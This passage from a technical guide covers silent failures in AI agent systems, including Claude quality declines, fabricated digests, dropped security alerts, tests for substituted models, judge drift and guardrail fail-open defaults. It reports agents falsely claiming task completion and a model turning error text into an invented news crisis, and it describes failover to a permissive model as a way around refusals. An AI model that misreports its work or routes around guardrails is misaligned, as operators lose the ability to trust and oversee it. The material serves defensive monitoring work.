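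Ng uses the episode to argue that excessive guardrails weaken defenders and that open models make the world safer. The case partly supports him, since a refusal hindered legitimate defensive work and an open model did the analysis instead. But it is a single case, described by an advocate of open models while details were still emerging, and Ng gives no figures for the delay or for the accuracy of GLM's analysis. Attack logs are also full of the commands that safety filters are designed to detect, and a filter that processes only the text may have no reliable way to distinguish a defender from an attacker.

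An agent's harness can switch models automatically after a 503 but pause after a refusal until a person has looked at the request. The pause leaves the decision to a person, as at Hugging Face, where people knew why they needed the analysis and chose the replacement model themselves. If the harness automatically sent every refused request to a more permissive model, failover would become a way around the guardrail, even when the refusal was correct.

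## Cases of degraded output that raised no alarm

An outage or a refusal gives the harness a signal to act on, but when a model keeps answering and its answers get worse, the agent carries on, and the fault tends to last until a person notices it. This happened to Anthropic's customers twice within a year, first because of bugs on the servers that run the Claude models and then because of changes to a harness.

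### Claude in August and September 2025

By late August 2025, developers were widely sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers from Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Three separate bugs turned out to be responsible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* summarizes the company's postmortem:

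- **Misrouted requests.** An error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips caused errors while the model was writing, so some replies contained odd characters or broken code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
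- **Poor word choices.** A compiler bug disrupted the step that finds the likeliest candidates for the next piece of text. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Users noticed the problems well before Anthropic had diagnosed them. The company's first notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), appeared on August 29 and covered only the Opus models. By then the Sonnet 4 routing bug had been active for 24 days, and it had not yet reached its worst hour. *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's official status page, first described that bug on September 9, five days after it ended. On September 12 Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models, announced that it had found the root causes, and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

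This was a gray failure, because customers could see a fault that the company's own checks missed. The overlapping bugs made it harder to diagnose, because each had different symptoms on different hardware and so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

If each call had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, about half of all kettle refunds, which take four calls each, would include at least one affected call. An affected call didn't necessarily produce a wrong answer, though. The corrupted output was probably the easiest problem for a harness to catch. IsDown's copy of the notice mentions malformed responses and trouble with tool calls, which a circuit breaker that counts invalid replies could have detected. The compiler bug could have led to a well-formed request for the wrong tool, which would pass the same check.

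Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places. Mike Hearn, a developer quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check small pieces of software for exact results. His objection has some merit for the compiler bug, since a test could compare the candidates the software picks with the correct ones, without judging the quality of whole answers. But unit tests cover only the situations that engineers think to test, and a bug that contributed to the next decline passed them.

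### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents) and an agent called Cowork, but not the API. A customer who monitored quality by sending test questions straight to the API would have found nothing wrong, because the changes were to the harness rather than the model.

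On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. The company announced the change inside the product, and most users kept the new default. It restored the high default on April 7 after more customers complained.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so each turn includes the reasons for its previous edits and tool calls. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the new code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared it on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the model lost the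 reasoning from the current turn as well. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more detail, 100 words in a final response. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on April 20.

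### Why internal testing missed the changes

Anthropic's tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and the company accepted the loss in exchange for speed but underestimated how much customers would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) is therefore a little too simple about the effort setting when it concludes that internal evaluations and staff use failed to catch any of the three problems.

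The caching bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and few tests leave a session idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

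The length limit passed several weeks of testing because the original evaluations were too narrow. A 3% drop is also small enough to be mistaken for ordinary variation between test runs.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations on every model for each change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually. These measures address the length limit most directly. A gradual release would help with a bug like the caching one only if the first users left sessions idle and someone compared their results with everyone else's.

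### Why the caching bug hurt long runs most

A short task finishes before the session can go idle, so the bug never affects it. A long run is more likely to include an hour's pause, and after that the model has only its latest block of reasoning until the process ends.

Suppose a coding agent works out that it must keep an old function because another company's program calls it, but notes this only in its reasoning. If that reasoning is lost during a pause, the agent may delete the function as unused code fifty turns later. A harness could reduce this risk by making the agent write its main decisions, with reasons, to a file and reread it after every pause.

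The bug also undermined otherwise sensible precautions. An agent that waited for a person's approval, or paused its calls during a provider outage, could easily pass the one-hour mark. It would then resume in a worse state than an agent that had never stopped.

Clearing the reasoning also changed the start of each request, so the provider could no longer reuse its stored work from the previous one. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast. A harness could measure the cost per turn, and an alert on it might have revealed the bug sooner than any quality test.

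### What outsiders could tell

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published the most detailed outside analysis, which covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. Laurenzo found that Claude Code had shifted from reading files before changing them to editing them almost immediately. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported this finding on April 14, nine days before Anthropic published its diagnosis.

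Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread part of the data because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. That is a fair objection to the measurements of reasoning depth, but hiding the reasoning wouldn't change how many files the agent read before an edit. The postmortem doesn't explain all of the analysis's findings either, because Laurenzo dated the start of the shift to late February, before any of the three changes. A feature from early February that let the model decide how much to reason about each task may also have contributed.

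Complaints could also narrow down the cause. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, described two weeks of sloppy work with the effort set to maximum. The caching bug could explain that, but the lower default effort couldn't, because he had overridden it.

The size of the decline remains unclear. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) repeats a claim by Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, that the firm had measured a 47% fall in code quality. Kennedy's figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3%, because his combines defects, security problems and completion rates, while Anthropic's measures the effect of one instruction on one evaluation. Neither figure measures how many customers' projects ended up with faulty code.

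Most of these complaints came from people watching the agent work. One user quoted by InfoQ said that a person can correct a weaker model during a conversation, but in an automated pipeline the drop in quality is "silent until 3 tasks downstream."

### Eight weeks inside one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs. The assistant connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as nightly summaries. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator still looked normal. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

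| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system or platform | 1 | A macOS text tool crashed on malformed characters and stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Software layers reduced "quota used up" to "Bad Gateway" |
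| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a false news analysis |
| Skipped operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody put it on the schedule |

Only the four fabrication incidents involved false content that reached the user as normal output. Wu calls this *fail-plausible*: the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable and false output. The clearest example came from a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes:

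1. A malformed character in a web page cut off a request to the model, and the server returned a 400 error.
2. A logging function wrote the error message to the same output stream that carried the job's data.
3. The harness stored the error messages where summaries of the notes belonged.
4. A second model call received them with an instruction to find common themes, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis."
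5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

No such crisis had occurred. The original error was visible at the first step, and the job could have stopped there, with a missing digest as the only consequence. The most important fix was a single operator that sent log messages to a separate stream. A better model might have recognized the error text even though the harness had labeled it as data, but a rule that rejects error messages in a data field is more dependable.

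One of the four fabrications came from a backup script, not a model. When the model call for a weekly review failed, the script sent out leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that the model had run.

The failure that went unnoticed longest was a backup that failed for 60 days because macOS was blocking access to the external drive. macOS also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

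### Who noticed, and how far the findings reach

A person reading the output found roughly 70% of the silent failures, often by noticing that a digest looked shallow or had never arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks caught almost none of the incidents, partly because a failure that a test caught at once would never have entered the study. In a separate review of 15 incidents, Wu found that the existing automated checks would have fully prevented none, while the checks added afterward would stop 13 from recurring.

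The study covers only one system. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, both built it and classified its failures, and no independent raters checked their work. Wu also set aside half an hour each week to read the assistant's output, so the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The data exclude any failure that nobody had found by June, so the failures that went unnoticed longest may be missing.

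A later discovery supports that last concern. In September, Wu found that two jobs had been saving notes without their content for about five months. The jobs called a storage program with options it didn't recognize. The program saved the name of the first option instead of the content, and reported success 327 times. Wu noticed only because a count that should have been positive was zero.

That case comes from *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), which describes an attempt to automate the reader's checking. Five fixed rules scan the assistant's output for known patterns, such as error codes in a news digest. If a rule flags the text, a language model examines it and must quote its evidence word for word. In tests, the rules caught all six known fabrications and wrongly flagged none of four good outputs. They missed all four fabrications of a new kind, which was nearly guaranteed because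 Wu had picked ones that no rule covered. The result still exposes a weakness in the design, because the language model reads only what the rules have flagged and so, under the normal settings, never sees a new kind of fabrication.

The automated reader flagged nothing in its first 12 recorded days of full operation. Wu did not call this a success, because there may have been nothing to catch. Of the 24 incidents that Wu labeled for the project, 16 left no text for such a reader to examine. The reader itself also failed silently ten times. In one case, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete report and reported it as cut off.

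Benchmarks suggest that silent failures are common beyond Wu's system. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures were plausible but unusable responses with no error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report finishing a task when the records show otherwise. On one benchmark, such false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. On another, the rate was 3% in a setting where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44% to 52% in the others. That fits the advice to check an agent's work against records the model didn't write, although, according to the paper, showing cause and effect would require more such settings. None of these figures measures how often a provider's fault causes the failure.

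### The security system that went quiet

Failover can hide a fault that would otherwise be obvious. *The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet* is a developer's account of a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. For each alert, the system posts a card in a team's chat room with a verdict and a recommended action, and a person approves any destructive action.

One afternoon the computer running the main model went down, and the harness switched to a backup model on another machine. Every request to the backup returned HTTP status 200 (success). The harness needed a verdict in a fixed format, but the backup left the verdict field empty. The next piece of code treated an empty field as "nothing to report" and posted no card, so it dropped every alert.

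No cards appeared for most of an hour before a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day. The developer then spent about 20 minutes checking the chat software before discovering that the main model was down. Without failover, the first call would have produced a connection error. The account omits how many alerts the system dropped and whether any were real attacks.

The system was in effect failing open, because it treated an alert without a verdict the same as a harmless one. The developer changed the code so that an empty verdict raises an error and the harness can try the other model. A scheduled test now sends a fake alert through the whole system and pages the developer if no card appears within a few minutes.

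Those repairs would catch the same failure again, but not a slightly different one. If the backup model labeled every alert "benign" and gave a believable reason, each verdict would be complete and each card would appear on time. The test should therefore use a clearly malicious alert and check the verdict on the card, not just that the card exists.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What changed | Who noticed | How long it lasted | Check that could have caught it |
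|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Routing, server settings and a compiler | Users | 30 days for the longest bug | The same test questions on every type of server |
| Claude Code, effort | A default setting | Users | 34 days | Logging the effort level, and testing the agent at the new one |
| Claude Code, caching | The reasoning sent to the model | Users | 15 days | A test with a pause of over an hour, or an alert on cost per turn |
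| Claude Code, length limit | The system prompt | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days | A broader evaluation before release |
| The false crisis | Error messages in place of data | The person reading the digest | Hours to days | A rule that rejects error text in data |
| Empty verdicts | The model in use after failover | A colleague | Most of an hour | Required fields, and a count of alerts against cards |

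People noticed the empty verdicts fastest, probably because the usual steady stream of cards in the chat room stopped. The Claude declines lasted weeks because most answers were still usable. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and all of them became public because somebody eventually noticed.

Counting outputs is the easiest of these checks. A harness that checks for one card per alert, or one full note per saved article, can detect missing output without judging its quality. This would have caught the empty verdicts within minutes, and a minimum length for each note might have caught Wu's empty notes on the first day. Neither check would catch a wrong answer of normal length.

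The right response also depends on which part changed. During the 2025 incident, a customer who noticed the decline could have moved the agent to another provider. In 2026, an agent with its own harness would not have needed to move, because the API was working normally. A team that relied on Claude Code could not have avoided the caching bug by switching from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6, because the bug affected both models. A team could more easily tell these situations apart if it recorded the model, harness version, effort setting and system prompt used in each run.

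People noticed most of these failures, so a shop that runs its agent unattended should still have someone read a sample of the outputs. If one output in twenty is bad, an employee who reads 20 random outputs a day has a 95% chance of seeing a bad one within three days. This assumes the employee can recognize a bad output, which for a refund means looking at the order as well as the email.

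## Statistical tests for a silently changed model

Customers noticed declines in Claude's quality long before anyone explained them, but most had only their impressions as evidence. A customer who wants firmer evidence can't inspect the provider's servers and has only the prompts it sent, the replies it received and the name of the model it requested. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what providers disclose, warns that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using.

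A language model's replies vary by chance, so a single different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The customer has to collect many replies from before and after a suspected change and work out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. A test's significance level is the probability of a false alarm when the model hasn't changed, and its power is the probability of detecting a real change.

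### Test prompts with known answers

The most direct method is to keep a fixed set of test prompts with known answers and track how many the model gets right. The shop could replay an old complaint about a $40 kettle and count a pass if the model requests a refund of exactly $40. To detect a fall in the pass rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, it needs *n* trials before the change and *n* after:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

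The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 87%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.203 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770. For a fall from 90% to 70%, it is 7.85 × 0.30 ÷ 0.04, or about 59. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a fault about seven times as large needs about a thirtieth as many trials. If the shop already has its earlier results and runs ten new trials an hour, it can detect the large fault in about six hours. It needs more than a week to detect the small one, which is about the size of the drop Anthropic eventually measured in Claude Code.

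A severe fault can also look small if it affects few requests. In its worst hour, the 2025 bug misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If those requests had passed 70% of the time and the rest 90%, the overall pass rate would have been 86.8%. Detecting that drop from 90% takes almost 1,600 trials on each side of the comparison.

A long record from a healthy period reduces the number of new trials needed. If the shop knows the original 90% rate almost exactly, about 840 new trials are enough to detect a fall to 87%.

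Frequent testing is still expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sending 100 algebra questions to GPT-4.1 every hour costs $332 a year. It also describes a project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Some model changes barely affect test scores. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with their quantized versions, which store numbers at lower precision and are cheaper to run. On a large multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its quantized version 77.84%. By the formula above, detecting that gap would take about 250,000 answers from each model.

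### Comparing the replies themselves

A pass rate discards most of the information in a reply. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself. Their test takes replies to the same prompts from two sources, such as a trusted copy of a model and a provider's API, or the same API in May and June. It counts the positions at which two replies contain the same token (a word or piece of a word), and then calculates:

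average matches within source A + average matches within source B − 2 × average matches between A and B

Suppose two replies from the May model match at 12 positions out of 50 on average, two from the June model also match at 12, and one from each month match at only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model hadn't changed, the statistic would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the replies into two random groups, recalculates the statistic and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the test flags a change. The statistic is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy.

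With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and watermarked ones, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave detectably different replies from the model Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

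Stability Monitor, a later system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), compares the meaning of replies instead of their exact tokens. It collects 800 replies of a few tokens each and converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then measures the distance between the new set and a baseline, and shuffles replies between the two sets to test whether that distance could be due to chance. In trials with hourly checks, a new model family, a new version, different inference software and quantization each triggered an alarm at the next check. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, took 18 checks to detect.

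### Tests that need only one token

Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, and these log-probabilities contain much more information than the token alone.

Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They average each candidate token's log-probability over a batch of requests and do the same for an earlier batch. Their test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. The log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because a provider processes requests in groups whose size depends on traffic, so checking for an exact match wouldn't work. The shuffling procedure again shows whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

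The team tested the method on small, deliberate changes to five open-weight models. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for the algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing, and could detect a single step of further training. Tracking costs $0.14 a year at one request an hour, but at that rate each comparison needs many hours of data.

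The team tracked 189 endpoints this way for more than four months and found 37 suspected but unconfirmed changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When the team asked providers about some of these changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

The main limitation is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them, and Cai and colleagues report that Anthropic didn't offer them as of March 2025.

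In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone by finding border inputs, which are prompts where a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose its most likely token, and most prompts do produce the same first token every time, but a border input sometimes produces one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then only one of the two tokens appears.

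The method works in three steps:

1. Try many very short prompts three times each, and keep those that give more than one answer.
2. Record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline.
3. At each later check, collect three replies per prompt and compare them with the baseline.

Three replies to one prompt are weak evidence, because when two tokens are equally likely, the model will give the same reply all three times in a quarter of cases. This would happen by chance on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

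On an expanded version of the earlier benchmark, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest competitor that used only text reached 0.88 for $67. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a model twice that size.

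### Audits for a substituted model

A provider may replace a model to save money, or send requests to a different version because the usual one is overloaded. Cai and colleagues tested how well several methods detect such substitutions. Asking the models to identify themselves revealed little. They usually named at most their family and developer, and gave correct details such as their size less than 5% of the time. Text classifiers trained to distinguish a model from its quantized version were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

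Partial substitution was the hardest to detect. Model equality testing could identify the quantized version of a large model when that version handled every request. When it handled only 20% of requests, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have for an unchanged model. A fault affecting 16% of requests, like the Claude routing bug at its worst, could also go undetected if it changed the text as little as quantization does.

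Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method is reliable against a provider determined to cheat, because the provider could recognize test prompts and send only those to the real model. They favor hardware that certifies which model is running. In their test it reduced throughput by less than 3% under load, but providers would have to install it. Software methods are better suited to detecting accidental faults, which don't single out test prompts, than deliberate cheating.

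A customer with its own copy of an open-weight model can also compare the API with that copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one reply from the API and about 100 from the local copy, then checks where the API's token ranks by the local model's probabilities. If the two models match, these ranks should be evenly spread.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler questions, which ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colors. Models differ in how often they pick each option. For each of five questions, a chi-squared test checks whether the two endpoints pick each option at the same rate. The method then combines the five results so that a large difference on one question can outweigh similar answers on the other four.

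An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For each of four models examined in detail, more than 99.5% of the audit's decisions were correct. But the tests included 15 substitutes for every honest endpoint, so the false alarm rate on an unchanged model could still be as high as 8%. In simulations, the method could also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute. A shop whose gateway should use a backup model only during outages could use that estimate to check how often the backup answers.

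| Method | What it compares | Requests per check | Reported cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 100 | $332 a year, hourly | AUC 0.878 |
| Model equality testing | Matching tokens in replies | 250 | Under $1 per audit | 77.4% median power |
| Stability Monitor | Meaning of short replies | 800 | Not given | Four of five kinds of change detected at the next check |
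| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 1 | $0.14 a year, hourly | AUC 0.915 |
| Border inputs | First tokens on near-tied prompts | 15 | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC 0.9 |
| Short lists of options | How often the model picks each option | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct decisions |

These results can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different models, prices and kinds of change. For instance, the 99.5% figure is for detecting completely different models, which is much easier than detecting one step of further training.

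### False alarms from checking every hour

A 5% significance level is reasonable for a single test, but an operator that tests a fresh batch of replies every hour at that level has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm a day (1 − 0.95²⁴) and should expect about 36 a month. If each alarm moved the agent to a backup provider, the agent would switch needlessly more than once a day on average.

Rechecking overlapping data also causes false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied a common monitoring test to data in which nothing had changed, repeating it on a rolling window after each new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs. In another 60 runs with a change, 16 of its alarms came before the change.

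The shop could make each test much stricter, but then it would take longer to notice real faults. A better solution is a sequential test, which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring. In one kind, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, at every test prompt, that the pass rate has fallen from 90% to 70%. A pass multiplies the gambler's money by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78, and a failure multiplies it by 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3. If the pass rate is still 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the gambler makes no profit on average.

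Ville's inequality, a theorem explained in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), then guarantees that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The shop can therefore check after every prompt and raise an alarm at $20, and its total chance of a false alarm will be at most 5%. Statisticians call such multipliers e-values. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this kind of test is equivalent to Abraham Wald's much older sequential probability ratio test, without the rule for stopping early when nothing seems wrong.

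If the pass rate has fallen to 70%, the gambler reaches $20 after 20 to 27 prompts on average. If it has fallen only to 87%, the same bets lose money over time and will probably never trigger an alarm. Bets designed for a fall to 87% would take roughly 650 to 700 prompts to reach $20. The shop can split the dollar between the two kinds of bet to cover both faults, but each alarm will then come slightly later. These figures assume that the shop knows the original 90% pass rate precisely.

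Stability Monitor also uses e-values to combine its checks. This is probably why it detected the small temperature change after 18 checks, although no single check was decisive.

### A changed model may not be a worse one

Most of these tests are designed to detect any change, including harmless ones. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it didn't show whether the replies had become worse. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model triggered an alarm, so anyone monitoring that endpoint would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

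Gao and colleagues found that differences in their statistic accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a set of coding problems. Two sources can produce very different text and still be equally accurate. Miao and colleagues found that a changed configuration could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same.

Missing a real fault is the more dangerous error for an agent. A test that checks the first token of the reply to "x" will miss many faults that develop later in a conversation. The Claude Code caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it was in the harness, so every test sent straight to the API would have passed.

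To detect such a fault, a team has to run the whole agent on realistic jobs, including long ones with pauses, which takes many model calls. If a coding run makes 200 calls, detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 70% takes about 11,800 calls after the change, and detecting a fall to 87% takes 354,000.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to trigger a more thorough investigation. A shop could check log-probabilities or border inputs every hour, and replay its test complaints when an alarm sounds. It should also run some full-length jobs on a schedule, even without an alarm.

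### When the measurement fails

A program can check the amount of a refund, but it can't easily check whether an email to a customer is clear and polite. Many companies use a second language model, called a judge, to grade such work. If the judge comes from the same provider as the agent's model, one fault can degrade both.

Suppose 5% of the agent's emails are normally bad and the judge catches 90% of them, so the dashboard shows a failure rate of 4.5%. A fault then raises the share of bad emails to 20% and reduces the judge's catch rate to 25%. The dashboard now shows 5%, barely more than before, even though the true failure rate has quadrupled.

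*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines this problem in general terms. A measurement is blind to a failure if it returns the same values as it would for a healthy system and no other signal reveals the difference. The paper also distinguishes failures that an available check would have caught from those that no available signal could reveal. This distinction is useful because a shop can catch the first kind by adding the missing check.

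The paper's evidence is much weaker than its definition. The abstract refers to 50 real-world incidents, but 14 of them are composites that Bajaj constructed. Of the 36 real ones, Bajaj classified 19, or 53%, as silent. Many came from court records, regulators and the press, which mostly cover failures that did serious harm, so the 53% is not an estimate of how often AI failures in general are silent. Only five were failures of evaluation itself. All five count as silent, but the paper's definition of that category makes this unavoidable.

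A second annotator put all 20 incidents in a sample into the same categories as Bajaj did. However, Bajaj discloses that this annotator wrote a paper Bajaj cites, and the agreement concerned the category of each failure, not whether it was silent. Bajaj also makes an arithmetic error in a worked example, stating that a credit-scoring system has used 50% of its allowance for failures when the paper's own formula gives 5%.

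The reason to use a judge from another provider is that one from the same provider could fail at the same time as the model it grades. Status-page records support this concern, since most of Anthropic's incidents affected several of its products at once, but Bajaj's figures don't measure how often the two fail together.

A judge can also change while the agent stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that after an update from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the judge's scores were the same. The pipeline still returned scores, but they no longer separated good work from bad. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, keeps a history of its judge's scores and compares each run with earlier ones. The comparison can reveal a sudden shift, but not whether the judge or the system it grades has changed.

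Li separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already graded. The current judge regrades some of them at regular intervals. Since the items and their human grades never change, a shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. In experiments on public datasets, when one Gemini model replaced another as judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter grading prompt, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another.

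If the judge and the agent seem to change at about the same time, as they would if one provider's fault degraded both, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge and leaves open whether the agent also changed. The shop would know not to trust the scores, but it would need people or a judge from another provider to find out whether the emails had become worse.

Anchors also can't show that the work itself has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can start to disagree with people because it is grading new kinds of cases. If the shop starts selling furniture, its judge may still grade the old kettle emails correctly but misjudge emails about damaged sofas. Someone has to grade a sample of the new emails by hand to notice this.

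## Guardrails that stop checking while the agent runs on

A guardrail can stop checking entirely while the agent keeps issuing refunds. This is a more complete failure than a judge that has drifted, which still returns scores that people can compare with their own grades. A default setting often determines whether the refunds stop or go out unchecked, and the developer may never have read about it.

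### What products do when a check can't run

Microsoft runs a content filter alongside the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud, checking prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without it. The reply arrives with status 200 and the model's full text. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the "content_filter_results" field, which Microsoft advises developers to check for.

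That check is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's example of a reply that passed the filter omits the field, so a harness can't rely on seeing a positive verdict. On a page about Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft also spells the field "content_filter_result", without the final "s". A harness that looks for the wrong name would treat every unfiltered reply as filtered. A developer can't make Microsoft's filter fail to see which spelling is right, so the harness should look for both, and its tests should include a made-up reply with each.

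Other guardrails run in a gateway, a server that relays a company's calls to its models, or in a software library inside the harness. Both often send the text to another company's service for checking, and what happens by default when that service fails can depend on which service it is. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* states that its NeMo Guardrails library has no single policy for failed checks. According to NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration*, the Cisco integration blocks content by default if Cisco's service fails. NVIDIA's *CrowdStrike AIDR integration* states that the CrowdStrike integration fails open, meaning it lets content through.

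The gateway LiteLLM has the same split. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* says a request fails if Amazon's Bedrock checking service is unreachable, but its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* gives fail-open as the default for a service from the company Gray Swan. MuleSoft's gateway, which can also call Bedrock, rejects the request. So does AISIX, a gateway from the company API7, according to its *Guardrail Behavior* page. The table also includes gaps in coverage, one of them from AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

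| Guardrail | Default when the check can't run | Sign of the failure | Gaps in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure content filter | Lets the text through | Status 200, with an error object in the reply | Audio models such as Whisper |
| AISIX | Blocks | Status 422 on most routes | Uploaded and downloaded files |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, called through LiteLLM or MuleSoft | Blocks | A failed request, with status 503 from MuleSoft | Tool calls, in LiteLLM; embedding, reranking and image generation models |
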